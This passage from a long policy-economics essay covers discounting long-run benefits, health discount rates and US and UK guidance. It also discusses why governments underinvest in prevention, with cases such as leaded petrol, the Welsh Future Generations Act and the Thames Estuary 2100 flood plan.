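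The main justification for lower rates is uncertainty. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% for ever, and nobody knows which. The council needs the average of the present values at those two rates, which differs from the present value at the average rate of 3%. For £3,000 in year 60, a rate of 1% gives £1,651 and a rate of 5% gives £161. Their average is £906, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.0%. In year 10 the corresponding rate is 2.8%, and in year 100 it is 1.7%.

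When the discount rate could be either 1% or 5%, the effective rate falls as the benefit gets further away. After a century at 5%, almost nothing remains of the benefit's value, so nearly all of the average present value comes from the possibility that the rate is 1%. Martin Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998).

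Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that a similar calculation seems to give the opposite answer. Over sixty years, an investment of £1 grows to £1.82 at a 1% return or £18.68 at 5%. If the two returns are equally likely, the average is £10.25, equivalent to a steady return of about 4%, and over longer periods the equivalent return rises towards 5%. By this argument, a distant benefit should be discounted at a high rate, because it has to beat a high average return.

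In 2010, Gollier and Weitzman published a solution they had agreed on. High returns tend to come with fast growth, which makes people richer and so less in need of an extra pound. Once the calculation includes this, the discount rate does fall for more distant dates.

The argument only works if the uncertainty lasts. If growth is high one year and low the next, the differences mostly cancel out over sixty years. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too small and too brief to justify much of a decline in the discount rate. The stronger reason for a decline is the possibility that growth settles at a lower level. Many of the people they surveyed expected growth to drop from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. On this basis, they estimate that the discount rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, less than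 under the old schedule.

Declining discount rates can also make governments reverse a decision without learning anything new. A government might have to choose between £1,000 in year 40 and £1,028 in year 41. Today the rate between those years is 2.5%, so waiting for the extra 2.8% looks worthwhile. In fifteen years, the payments will be 25 and 26 years away, the rate between them will be 3%, and the earlier one will look better. If the lower rate reflects uncertainty about growth, officials should revise it using what they have learned by then, and the reversal may be reasonable. But applying the same table of rates without checking the evidence would be a mistake.

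Freeman and Groom recommend not using the table of discount rates beyond 125 years, because tiny changes in the rate have enormous effects over such long periods. They propose that officials instead directly estimate the welfare of the people affected. Few school or flood defence projects would need this.

### Discounting health

For many years the British government discounted health at 1.5%, based on the Ramsey rule. An extra pound is worth less to someone who is richer, but an extra year of healthy life probably isn't. Subtracting the 2% wealth effect from the old 3.5% rate therefore leaves 1.5%.

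Under the old schedule, £1 of ordinary benefit a year for a century had a total present value of £29.81, while £1 a year of health benefit came to £54.36. Under the guidance for flood projects, appraisers were to use the lower rate for risks to life, mental health, stress and the work of the emergency services. They therefore needed two rates to appraise a single flood wall, because damage to houses was discounted at a higher rate than harm to the people living in them.

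Freeman and Groom want to replace this arrangement with a single rate. Officials would value each future year's health benefits in pounds, let the value of health rise as people get richer, and then discount it at the same rate as everything else. If that value rises by 2% a year, discounting it at 3.5% has almost the same effect as discounting an unchanging value at 1.5%.

In the old version of the council's example, the £3,000 consisted of £900 in higher pay and £2,100 in better health. Its present value under the old rules was £1,664. At a 3% discount rate, with the value of health rising by 2% a year, it would be £1,938, but if an official forgot to increase the value of health, it would be only £1,236. Ending the separate discount rate for health without also raising the value of health each year would therefore sharply reduce the value of preventing disease in later life.

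It also isn't clear that 2% is right. Freeman and Groom accept it as a possible default, but they want researchers to measure how much more people are willing to pay for health as their incomes rise. Their growth forecast is 1.5%, so an increase of 2% would mean that the value of health rises faster than income. If it rose by 1.5% instead, health would again lose about 1.5% of its weight a year.

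Discounting health at a lower rate than money can lead to an odd conclusion, which Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin identified in 1983. Suppose £30,000 buys one QALY this year and would buy the same in any later year. If money is discounted at 3.5% and health at 1.5%, waiting ten years cuts the apparent cost to about £24,700 per QALY. Waiting another ten years cuts it again, so the best plan seems to be never to start. In practice, health services mostly decide whether to fund a treatment, not when, and a patient who needs it now can't wait. But the paradox is a good reason to state openly that the value of health is rising, instead of leaving this implicit in a lower discount rate.

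*The Social Discount Rate Shift*, from York Health Economics Consortium, points out that people can save or borrow money but can't save five years of good health for later. It adds that health scores have a ceiling, so many people would accept slightly worse health today to be healthier in old age. These points count against assuming that people are as impatient about health as they are about money, though they don't establish a particular discount rate.

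NICE's 2022 manual discounts both costs and QALYs at 3.5% a year. The treatment in the earlier example, which costs £120,000 and relieves ten years of pain, gained 4 QALYs before discounting. If the first year keeps its full weight, discounting reduces this to 3.44 QALYs and raises the cost per QALY from £30,000 to about £34,900, barely within NICE's range. At a rate of 1.5%, the cost per QALY would be about £32,000. Discounting has a much larger effect on a vaccine or a change in diet that prevents disease fifty years later.

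### The American rates

The United States has changed its discount rates twice in recent years. Under 2003 guidance known as Circular A-4, federal agencies were to assess regulations at both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate was based on the average return on long-term government debt after inflation, used as an estimate of how people trade consumption now against consumption later. The 7% rate was the average pre-tax return on private capital, for regulations whose costs mainly displace business investment.

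In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both discount rates with 2%, largely because returns on government debt had fallen. In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to withdraw the new guidance and restore the 2003 version.

Under the two restored rates, the council's programme gains £236 per child at 3% but loses £606 at 7%. Reporting both results shows a decision-maker that the rate matters, but it doesn't help her choose. The 2003 guidance allows agencies to add a lower rate when a regulation affects future generations. Under it, agencies should also discount health at the same rate as money, without the special rate that Britain used.

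### Ethical rates and market rates

The American discount rate of 7% and the British rate of 3% partly reflect different ideas of what a discount rate is for. Under the British approach, called social time preference, officials start from how much weight society ought to give later benefits. The alternative is to start from the social opportunity cost, which is the return the money could have earned elsewhere.

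The dispute became famous through climate change. In 2006 Nicholas Stern's review for the British government used a δ of 0.1%, a μ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), argued that such a low rate conflicted with how people save and invest. He chose parameters that matched market returns, which gave a rate of about 5.5%. The council's £3,000 would be worth £1,977 at Stern's rate and £602 at Nordhaus's.

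The argument for market rates is hard to dismiss. If the council could invest £1,000 for each person at 5% above inflation, it would have £4,322 for each of them after thirty years. Giving each 35-year-old that sum instead of a benefit worth £3,000 would leave them all better off. A government that ignores this may spend money on projects that do less for future people than ordinary investment would.

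However, the comparison assumes that the council would set up the fund, that the fund would be left untouched for thirty years, and that the money would go to the same people. If the council would otherwise spend the money on filling potholes, the children don't give up the return on shares. Market prices also depend on the choices of adults with money to invest, so five-year-olds have no say in them. A return of 5% usually involves risk, so comparing it with a safe benefit is unfair.

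CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommended keeping the ethical approach in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*. So did most of the people surveyed by Freeman and Groom. Freeman and Groom agreed, but also used market rates as a check, and they think economists have exaggerated the gap between the two approaches. Safe, inflation-protected government bonds paid a little over 2% in June 2026, close to the 1.875% from the Ramsey rule. Most of the remaining disagreement is about the price of risk, where the two approaches gave 0.5% and 1.9%.

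Some comparisons make the gap look larger than it is. A participant in York Health Economics Consortium's discussion contrasted the Treasury's 3% rate with a yield of around 5% on five-year government bonds. But the yield on an ordinary bond includes compensation for expected inflation, while the Treasury's 3% is on top of inflation. If inflation is 3%, a bond that pays 5% has a real return of about 2%.

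Bond prices can show how impatient today's investors are, but they can't settle the ethical question of whether a government should be equally impatient when it makes decisions for children.

### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

The effect of pure time preference is small at first but grows large over decades. At the British figure of 0.5% a year, a person's wellbeing thirty years from now counts 14% less than the same wellbeing today, and sixty years from now it counts 26% less. At the 1.5% that Nordhaus used, the reductions are 36% and 59%. These reductions apply even if the future person is no richer and the benefit is certain to arrive.

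Ramsey himself called this kind of discounting "ethically indefensible". Henry Sidgwick had argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the date of someone's happiness makes no difference to its value. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, compares time with distance. Nobody thinks that an injury matters less for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it, and it is hard to see why it should matter less for each year.

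Most people are impatient, and this can be a mistake. For example, people who put off going to the dentist often regret it. Even if it is acceptable for adults to neglect their own future, it doesn't follow that a council may neglect a child's.

One defence of a positive rate appeals to special ties. Parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, and perhaps a generation may likewise put itself and its children ahead of people it will never meet. Kenneth Arrow defended such a view in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). Parfit accepts that such ties can matter but denies that they justify discounting by a percentage each year. The ties weaken from one generation to the next rather than steadily each year, and they don't excuse causing serious harm to strangers.

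For decisions with effects over ten to sixty years, special ties give even less support to discounting. The 35-year-old who benefits from the council's teaching is the same person as the five-year-old who receives it, and the council has the same duties to her throughout. Parfit took seriously the idea that someone who has changed a lot is only weakly connected to her earlier self. But that would be a reason to discount for how much people change rather than for time itself, and change varies between people and slows down in adulthood.

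Another defence is that humanity may not survive to enjoy the benefit. Stern chose his 0.1% for this reason alone. That rate implies a 97% chance of surviving thirty years and a 94% chance of surviving sixty. If the true risk is higher, the rate should be higher too. But on this argument a future benefit is less likely, not less valuable, so philosophers who reject pure time preference can accept it completely. An appraiser could also include the same risk by reducing the expected benefit.

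The most troublesome argument is that if every later person counts equally, and there may be a great many of them, even a small permanent gain for them could justify huge sacrifices today. Partha Dasgupta illustrated the problem in 2007 with a simple model of saving. When investment returns 4% and μ is 1, Stern's δ of 0.1% implies that people should save 97.5% of everything they produce, which hardly anyone believes they have a duty to do.

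A higher δ lowers this figure, but not enough to be a convincing solution. At 1.5%, people in the model should still save 62.5%. Raising μ to 2 while leaving δ at 0.1% lowers the figure below 49%, because the people who save are poorer than those who benefit, and a higher μ gives their poverty more weight. The model also leaves out technical progress, which makes later people richer even if nobody saves for them.

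Parfit answers more directly that if morality can't require people to make extreme sacrifices, a government should limit the sacrifice instead of pretending that later suffering matters less. That seems right, and the limit would rarely apply to a decision the size of the council's, which would cost taxpayers £1,000 per child. The strongest practical case for keeping a small positive rate is that people disagree about the ethics and the government has to choose some rate. Freeman and Groom found few good estimates of what the public thinks and kept 0.5% largely on the advice of experts.

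If the Treasury set δ to zero and changed nothing else, the standard rate would be 2.5% and the council's benefit would be worth £1,430 instead of £1,236. For a benefit in year 30, the old philosophical dispute over δ therefore makes no more difference than a half-percentage-point change in the allowance for risk.

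## Whether governments act on long-run consequences

At the Treasury's 3% rate, the council's extra teaching is worth £236 more per child than it costs, but the councillors still have to vote for it. A good estimate can help persuade them. In experiments reported in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told randomly selected Brazilian mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

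Officials often don't act on evidence, even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run on their own letters and messages. The cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities were much more likely to adopt a change to a letter they already sent than to start sending a new one.

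Letters are cheap and work within weeks. But a programme that costs £1,000 a child now and brings benefits in thirty years has to survive elections and changes of government, overcome organised opponents and comply with budget rules.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied whether American voters reward a president's party for preparing for disasters or only for paying out afterwards. They combined data on federal spending, disaster damage and votes in about 3,100 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief spending included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness spending included flood control and emergency planning. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, such as exposure to hurricanes, and for national swings between elections.

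When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

Yet preparedness seems to have been very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it reduced damage by $7.37 in the next election cycle. Assuming 4% interest and defences that lose 6% of their effectiveness a year, they put the total benefit of each dollar at about $15. But the government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, nearly 16 times as much.

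The standard error of the $7.37 estimate implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end is above a dollar. But the estimate is an average for projects the government chose to fund. If officials had already picked the most urgent ones, the next project would save less.

Despite the study's title, the results don't show that voters undervalue the future. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not shared relief such as clearing debris. Since 99.6% of preparedness spending went on shared projects, voters may have failed to reward it simply because they preferred direct payments. They also didn't reward preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, which Healy and Malhotra took as a sign that delayed credit wasn't the main problem. But a levee finished before an election may not hold back a flood until years afterwards, so this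 test can't rule out delay as the reason.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put disaster prevention ahead of disaster relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. The answers changed fairly little after respondents read ten arguments for the other side.

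Gilens and colleagues also described a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Compared with not increasing spending, paying for prevention raised the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, while paying for relief raised it by 1.5 points.

These respondents knew what the governor had done, while real voters may never hear about a flood that didn't happen. That would explain how the two studies can both be right, because people can want prevention and still fail to reward it. Gilens and colleagues offer a little evidence from real votes. Voters approved nine of the eleven disaster-prevention referendums that state legislatures had put on general election ballots (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. One different result would have erased the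 gap. Voters in a referendum can also see exactly what they are paying for, which they can't in an ordinary election.

Evidence from France is consistent with the earlier election results. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, examined mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020 and found that a natural disaster reduced their chances. Prevention plans reduced the harm to the town's budget, but voters didn't reward the mayors for them.

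Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, a survey experiment by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), found that the American public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the same research showed that state legislators wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicise a new flood wall, and voters can't reward politicians for a wall they haven't heard about.

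If lack of attention is the obstacle, publicity might help. In the late 1990s, Project Impact, a federal disaster agency program that involved local businesses and residents, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in those counties between 1996 and 2000 than in others. But the agency chose the communities, so they may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. The program was credited with limiting the earthquake's damage.

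Disasters attract attention too, but not for long. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions differed, which explains some of the drop but surely not all of it.

### Later governments and present losers

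The benefits of the extra teaching appear long after today's councillors have left, so their successors can take the credit. A later council could also cancel the programme halfway, which gives today's councillors another reason not to start. Economists call this time inconsistency, because a plan that looks best now may not look best to the people who have to carry it out. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021) lists it among the main causes of short-term government, along with uncertainty, bias and election incentives.

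The people who would pay for a policy with long-run benefits exist now and may be well organised. Suppose that a limit on sugar in baby food would cost ten manufacturers £5 million each, and that better health in middle age would be worth £20 today to each of 5 million people. The limit would produce benefits worth £100 million at a cost of £50 million. But each manufacturer has a reason to spend heavily on lawyers and lobbyists, while no parent has a reason to spend more than £20 opposing them, and the babies can't do anything. Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

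Some losers are ordinary residents. If the council pays for the teaching by repairing fewer roads, drivers will notice the potholes within months.

### What a ten-year budget leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, normally over the next ten years. These estimates matter because budget rules can require Congress to offset new spending with higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. A ten-year estimate would leave out the £200 per child in extra tax from the council's programme, because it arrives in year 30.

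Child health insurance has the same problem. A five-year-old who gains Medicaid cover will be 15 when the ten-year window closes, too young to have paid much tax. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser estimate that children's Medicaid returns $1.78 per dollar spent, but mostly in later years. Conventional CBO estimates also hold the size of the economy fixed, so they generally exclude tax from higher earnings even within the ten years.

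The CBO's own researchers have looked further ahead. In *Exploring the Effects of Medicaid During Childhood on the Economy and the Budget* (2023), Ash, Carrington and colleagues estimated that later budget gains could offset half or more of the initial spending on children, depending on the discount rate. That is less than $1.78 per dollar, but well above zero. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to let the CBO estimate savings from preventive health care over two further decades, but the Senate didn't pass it.

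There are good reasons for a short window. Predictions of long-run effects based on early measurements are often wrong, and a sponsor who could pay for spending today with savings promised in 2056 would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. One Senate rule does apply beyond the window. It can block a bill that uses a fast-track budget procedure if the bill would add to later deficits, but it doesn't let long-run savings pay for the bill.

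A longer budget window wouldn't always help prevention either. In 2012 the CBO projected how a higher cigarette tax would affect federal finances through 2085. Better health would reduce government health spending at first, but people would then live longer and draw more in pensions and medical care. A budget counts those extra years as a cost however long its window, so it can't replace an appraisal of what the policy is worth.

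### When governments do invest

Some governments have accepted costs now for benefits decades later, and pensions are the best-studied example. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), Jacobs traced pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States over more than a century. He argues that a long-term investment has to meet three conditions.

A government must feel safe enough from electoral punishment to impose the cost of a long-term investment, because voters have limited attention and notice the cost more easily than the benefit. Politicians must also believe the forecast of a large social return, even though the policy's long-term effects are complex. Finally, the government needs the institutional capacity to bring interest groups into a bargain. Employers and workers might both gain from a well-funded pension scheme in forty years, but each group would usually prefer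 to make the other pay more today.

Canada's 1998 pension reform, one of Jacobs's cases, shows how these conditions can occur together. Government actuaries had projected that, without reform, contributions would have to rise from about 6% of covered earnings to more than 14% by 2030. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise them to 9.9% by 2003 and invest the surplus in a separate fund. The governing Liberals faced a divided opposition, and the forecast depended largely on the ages of people already alive. Any major change also needed the consent of two thirds of the provinces, with two thirds of the population, so a later government couldn't easily undo the agreement.

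The second hurdle would be harder for the council's teaching to clear because its forecast is much less certain, and a councillor who doubts it isn't necessarily being short-sighted. In *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies* (2016), Jacobs notes that democracies vary widely in their willingness to invest in the future, and that researchers have mostly studied who gains from policies and paid little attention to when.

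### Taking lead out of petrol

Removing lead from petrol is among the clearest successes in protecting children's long-run health, though it took most of a century. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers died after making it at a refinery in New Jersey. The US Surgeon General called a conference the next year, but his expert committee found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, most of which the lead industry paid for over the next four decades.

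In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans typically had about a hundred times as much lead in their bodies as was natural. The first large cuts in the use of lead in petrol came in large part because lead ruined catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in the mid-1970s to reduce other pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. It also limited lead in petrol to protect health. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, challenged those limits in court and lost in 1976.

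Better evidence about children soon came from Herbert Needleman and colleagues (1979), who measured the lead in baby teeth shed by schoolchildren near Boston. Children with high levels scored about four points lower on IQ tests than children with low levels, and their teachers rated them as more distractible and less organised. The study was observational, so critics could argue that other differences between the children explained the results. National health surveys showed that average blood lead fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. Blood lead therefore gave officials an early measure that responded to policy within months.

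In 1982 the EPA considered relaxing its limits on lead in petrol to help small refiners, but tightened them instead. The agency's *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (1985) then compared the existing limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol with a limit of 0.1 grams. Its estimates for 1986 were as follows.

| Effect of the lower limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
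|---|---|
| Less high blood pressure in adults | 5,900 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 910 |
| Better health and schooling for children | 600 |
| Less pollution of other kinds | 220 |
| Better fuel economy | 190 |
| Extra cost of refining | −610 |

The analysts based the children's figure on the roughly 172,000 children they expected the rule to keep below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which doctors then intervened. For each child, they counted savings of about $900 on medical care and $2,600 on extra teaching, for a total of roughly $600 million. They didn't count lower pay in adulthood, or any harm to children whose lead stayed below that level.

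The benefit for adults' blood pressure was much larger, but the research behind it was new, so the EPA did not rely on it. Even without counting that benefit, the rule produced a net gain of about $1.3 billion in one year. The agency cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986. Refiners that cut lead faster than required could sell credits to others or save them for later, which made the change cheaper for those that needed more time. Congress banned leaded petrol for ordinary road vehicles from 1996.

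Between 1976–80 and 1991–94, average blood lead in American children aged one to five fell from about 15 to 2.7 micrograms per decilitre. The share with 10 micrograms or more fell from 88% to about 4%. Cutting lead in petrol was the largest cause, though manufacturers had also stopped using lead solder in food cans.

Economists later estimated a benefit that the 1985 analysis had left out. In *Economic Gains Resulting from the Reduction in Children's Exposure to Lead in the United States* (2002), Grosse and colleagues calculated that children in the late 1990s had IQs 2.2 to 4.7 points higher than they would have had at late-1970s lead levels. They valued this gain at $110 billion to $319 billion in extra lifetime earnings for each year's births, or about $29,000 to $84,000 per child. These figures cover the whole fall in lead exposure, so they aren't directly comparable with the EPA's $600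 million. They also depend on the usual relation between IQ and pay, and so have all the weaknesses of a surrogate index. Still, the official analysis probably omitted the largest benefit to children.

Good evidence clearly mattered, since it turned a proposal to relax the limits into a 91% cut. But the savings on car maintenance alone exceeded the cost of refining in the same year, and they went to people who could vote. The case shows that a government can protect children's long-run health when doing so also brings immediate savings. It is weak evidence that the same government would have acted for the sake of the children's later earnings alone. Even with these advantages, the 1985 rule came about sixty years after the first deaths. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

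### The Welsh experiment

Wales has tried to make long-term thinking a legal duty. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 covers more than 50 public bodies, including ministers, councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales, and take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. In doing so, it must balance short-term needs against long-term ones, try to prevent problems, work with other bodies and involve the public. Under official guidance, bodies should look at least ten years ahead, and preferably 25. Local boards of public services must also assess wellbeing in their areas and produce plans (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025).

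The commissioner can advise public bodies, review how they work and make recommendations. A body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to achieve the same goal, and it must publish its response. The commissioner can't veto a decision or impose a fine. The courts have also done little to enforce the Act. In 2019 a High Court judge refused to let campaigners use it to challenge the closure of a secondary school, calling its duty deliberately vague, general and aspirational.

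The best-known decision associated with the Act came in the same year, when the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected a new stretch of the M4 motorway around Newport. The road would have cost well over £1 billion and crossed protected wetlands. The commissioner at the time, Sophie Howe, had argued that it conflicted with the Act and that the money should go to public transport. Drakeford overruled a planning inspector who had supported the road. It is hard to tell how much the Act contributed, because Drakeford gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons, and his government's own lawyers had argued at the public inquiry that the road complied with the Act. A duty to balance so many goals can support either decision. The Act did give the road's opponents the support of a public official and legal terms in which to make their case.

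The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) takes a favourable view of the Act's first ten years, crediting it with helping to drive significant change, including ambitious transport policies. The Auditor General for Wales' *No time to lose* (2025), which draws on five years of audits in areas such as housing, health and social care, is more critical. The Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, found good examples but concluded that the Act "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended", according to Audit Wales. Some public bodies had given it "little or no explicit consideration".

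The Act has done poorly on preventive spending, which is a harder test than the wording of plans. The health service has cut funding for preventive measures as it struggles to treat people who are already ill, according to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* (2025). The commissioner's report called this "an act of collective self-sabotage". The Act requires health boards to prevent illness but gives them no extra money to do it, and patients waiting for an operation are much more visible than people who will avoid diabetes in 2050.

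National statistics can't show whether the Act works. The Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* found improvement since 2015 in half of 20 assessments of progress towards national milestones. Nobody knows how many would have improved without the Act, and England would be an imperfect comparison because it differs in funding and politics too. The audits mostly examine how bodies make decisions. In a review of the Welsh Revenue Authority, for example, Audit Wales (2026) noted that the tax agency had studied how other organisations set their objectives and asked the commissioner for advice. Such steps are sensible, but an agency can take them all and still choose the same policies as before.

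Similar bodies elsewhere have been fragile. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001, with power to demand information and comment on bills, but didn't replace its commissioner when his term ended in 2006. Hungary appointed a parliamentary commissioner in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman a few years later. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future, which mainly studies long-term issues and advises, has lasted since 1993. Governments have a reason to abolish a body that can delay their plans, so the powers that would make such a body useful may also shorten its life. Cargill and John's book proposes going further, with impact assessments for posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber to represent future generations, which no national government has tried.

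The European Union is at an earlier stage. In December 2024 Glenn Micallef became the first European commissioner with intergenerational fairness in his title. The European Commission consulted a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens in the autumn of 2025 and planned to publish a strategy in 2026. A Commission strategy can set aims and propose ways of checking new policies, but it doesn't bind national governments, which control most spending on schools, health care and pensions.

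## Changing course as evidence arrives

A council that votes for extra teaching this year can vote again next year, and a government that needs a higher flood barrier by 2070 doesn't have to order it today. When long-term effects are uncertain, being able to decide in stages has a value of its own, which economists have a way to calculate.

### The value of waiting

Suppose a project costs 100, and the government can't recover the money once it's spent. The benefits will be worth either 180 or 40 in present value, with equal probability. The average is 110, so building now has an expected net value of 10, and the project would pass an ordinary appraisal.

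Now suppose the government could wait and find out which case it is in. It would build only in the good case, where it gains 80, and would otherwise spend nothing. The good case has a one-in-two chance, so waiting is worth 40 on average, which is 30 more than building now.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this argument for natural areas that could not be restored after being built on. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The extra 30 is the quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

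The gain from waiting depends on the commitment being hard to reverse. If the government could sell the project for 70 in the bad case, it would lose only 30, and building now would be worth 25. With a full refund, building now would be worth 40, the same as waiting.

The evidence must also be accurate enough to change the decision. Suppose it is right 80% of the time. When it is favorable, the average return is 152, so building gains 52. That happens half the time, so waiting is worth 26. If the evidence is right less than about 57% of the time, the government should build regardless of what it shows, so waiting for it gains nothing. Early measurements of late effects can easily be that inaccurate.

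Delay also causes losses. If it takes an amount d from the good case, waiting is worth (80 − d)/2. This equals 10 when d is 60, so waiting is worse than acting now once delay takes more than 60 from the good case. If delay only moves the outcomes later, discounting at 3% takes about 47 years to reduce the value of waiting from 40 to 10. What people lose in the meantime is usually larger than the effect of discounting.

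This argument for waiting is easy to abuse, as decades of industry-funded research on leaded petrol suggest. Waiting has quasi-option value only if somebody is likely to learn something that could change the decision.

### Why childhood can't wait

A five-year-old gets no benefit if the council waits to learn how the teaching affects pay at 35, because by then she will be 35 herself. Suppose the teaching costs £1,000 per child and is equally likely to be worth £1,800 or £400 today. For this child, starting now is worth £100 on average and waiting is worth nothing.

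However, the council teaches a new class every year, so it can use what it learns from one class to decide about the next. Suppose 1,000 children start school each year and the council is planning for twenty years. If it teaches all of them, the programme is worth £100 for each of 20,000 children, or £2 million, before any discounting for later years. If it teaches nobody, it gains nothing and learns nothing, unless another council runs a trial.

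It could instead teach a randomly chosen half of each class for five years, and then either teach everyone or stop. Teaching the first 2,500 pupils is worth £250,000 on average. If the comparison always shows correctly whether to continue, the average benefit for the next 15,000 children is £400 each, for a total of £6.25 million. If it is right only 80% of the time, the total is still £4.15 million, about twice the value of teaching everyone from the start.

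If the teaching works, testing it this way means that each of the 2,500 children who lose the draw misses a benefit worth £1,800. The draw is easier to defend if the council could only afford half the places in those years anyway. After five years the oldest pupils would be only about ten, so the council would have to rely on early measurements.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 Plan

The best-known public plan built around staged decisions is the Thames Estuary 2100 Plan, which protects London from tidal flooding. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the first version with its partners in 2012. The plan covers 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion, according to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the first ten years of monitoring.

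Walls along the river upstream of the Thames Barrier hold back ordinary high tides. When staff expect a tide too high for the walls, often because of a storm in the North Sea, they close the Barrier's gates. As the sea rises, they will have to close the gates more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. The Environment Agency has therefore set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. Raising the walls reduces closures because the river can then take higher tides safely.

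The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives seven options for the later part of the century. Engineers could upgrade the existing Barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to store floodwater. They could build a new barrier further downstream, at Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with either one set of gates or two sets of gates plus locks for ships. They could also add locks and a second set of gates to the existing Barrier.

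Current projections of sea-level rise don't justify the cost of a second set of gates, although the agency expects to need one by 2120 whichever option it chooses first. The four options with a single set have very similar costs and benefits, so choosing early would gain little and could be expensive if the sea rises faster or slower than expected.

A drawback of keeping the options open is that the agency needs rights to land for all of them until it chooses, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. It has marked out areas of interest covering 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, which it plans to narrow down.

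The Environment Agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, Barrier closures, and the number of people and properties at risk. It reviews them every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. If sea level is projected to rise a little faster, the agency brings deadlines forward. If the projections change a lot, it can switch to another option.

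The required heights of the defences stay the same and only the dates change, so an engineer can design a wall now without knowing exactly which year London will need it.

By 2021 there was good reason to move some dates. Between 1911 and 2018 the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rose by about 1.4 mm a year relative to the land. From 1990 to 2018 the average was 3.6 mm. The agency completed its first full update in 2023, with these changes:

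| Step | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose an option for the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream defences, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

In 2012, the Environment Agency favoured two options, upgrading the existing Thames Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. New estimates brought the costs and benefits of all the options closer together, so the agency kept every option open and promised to reassess them by 2030. It also brought the choice forward to allow enough time for planning and approval, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

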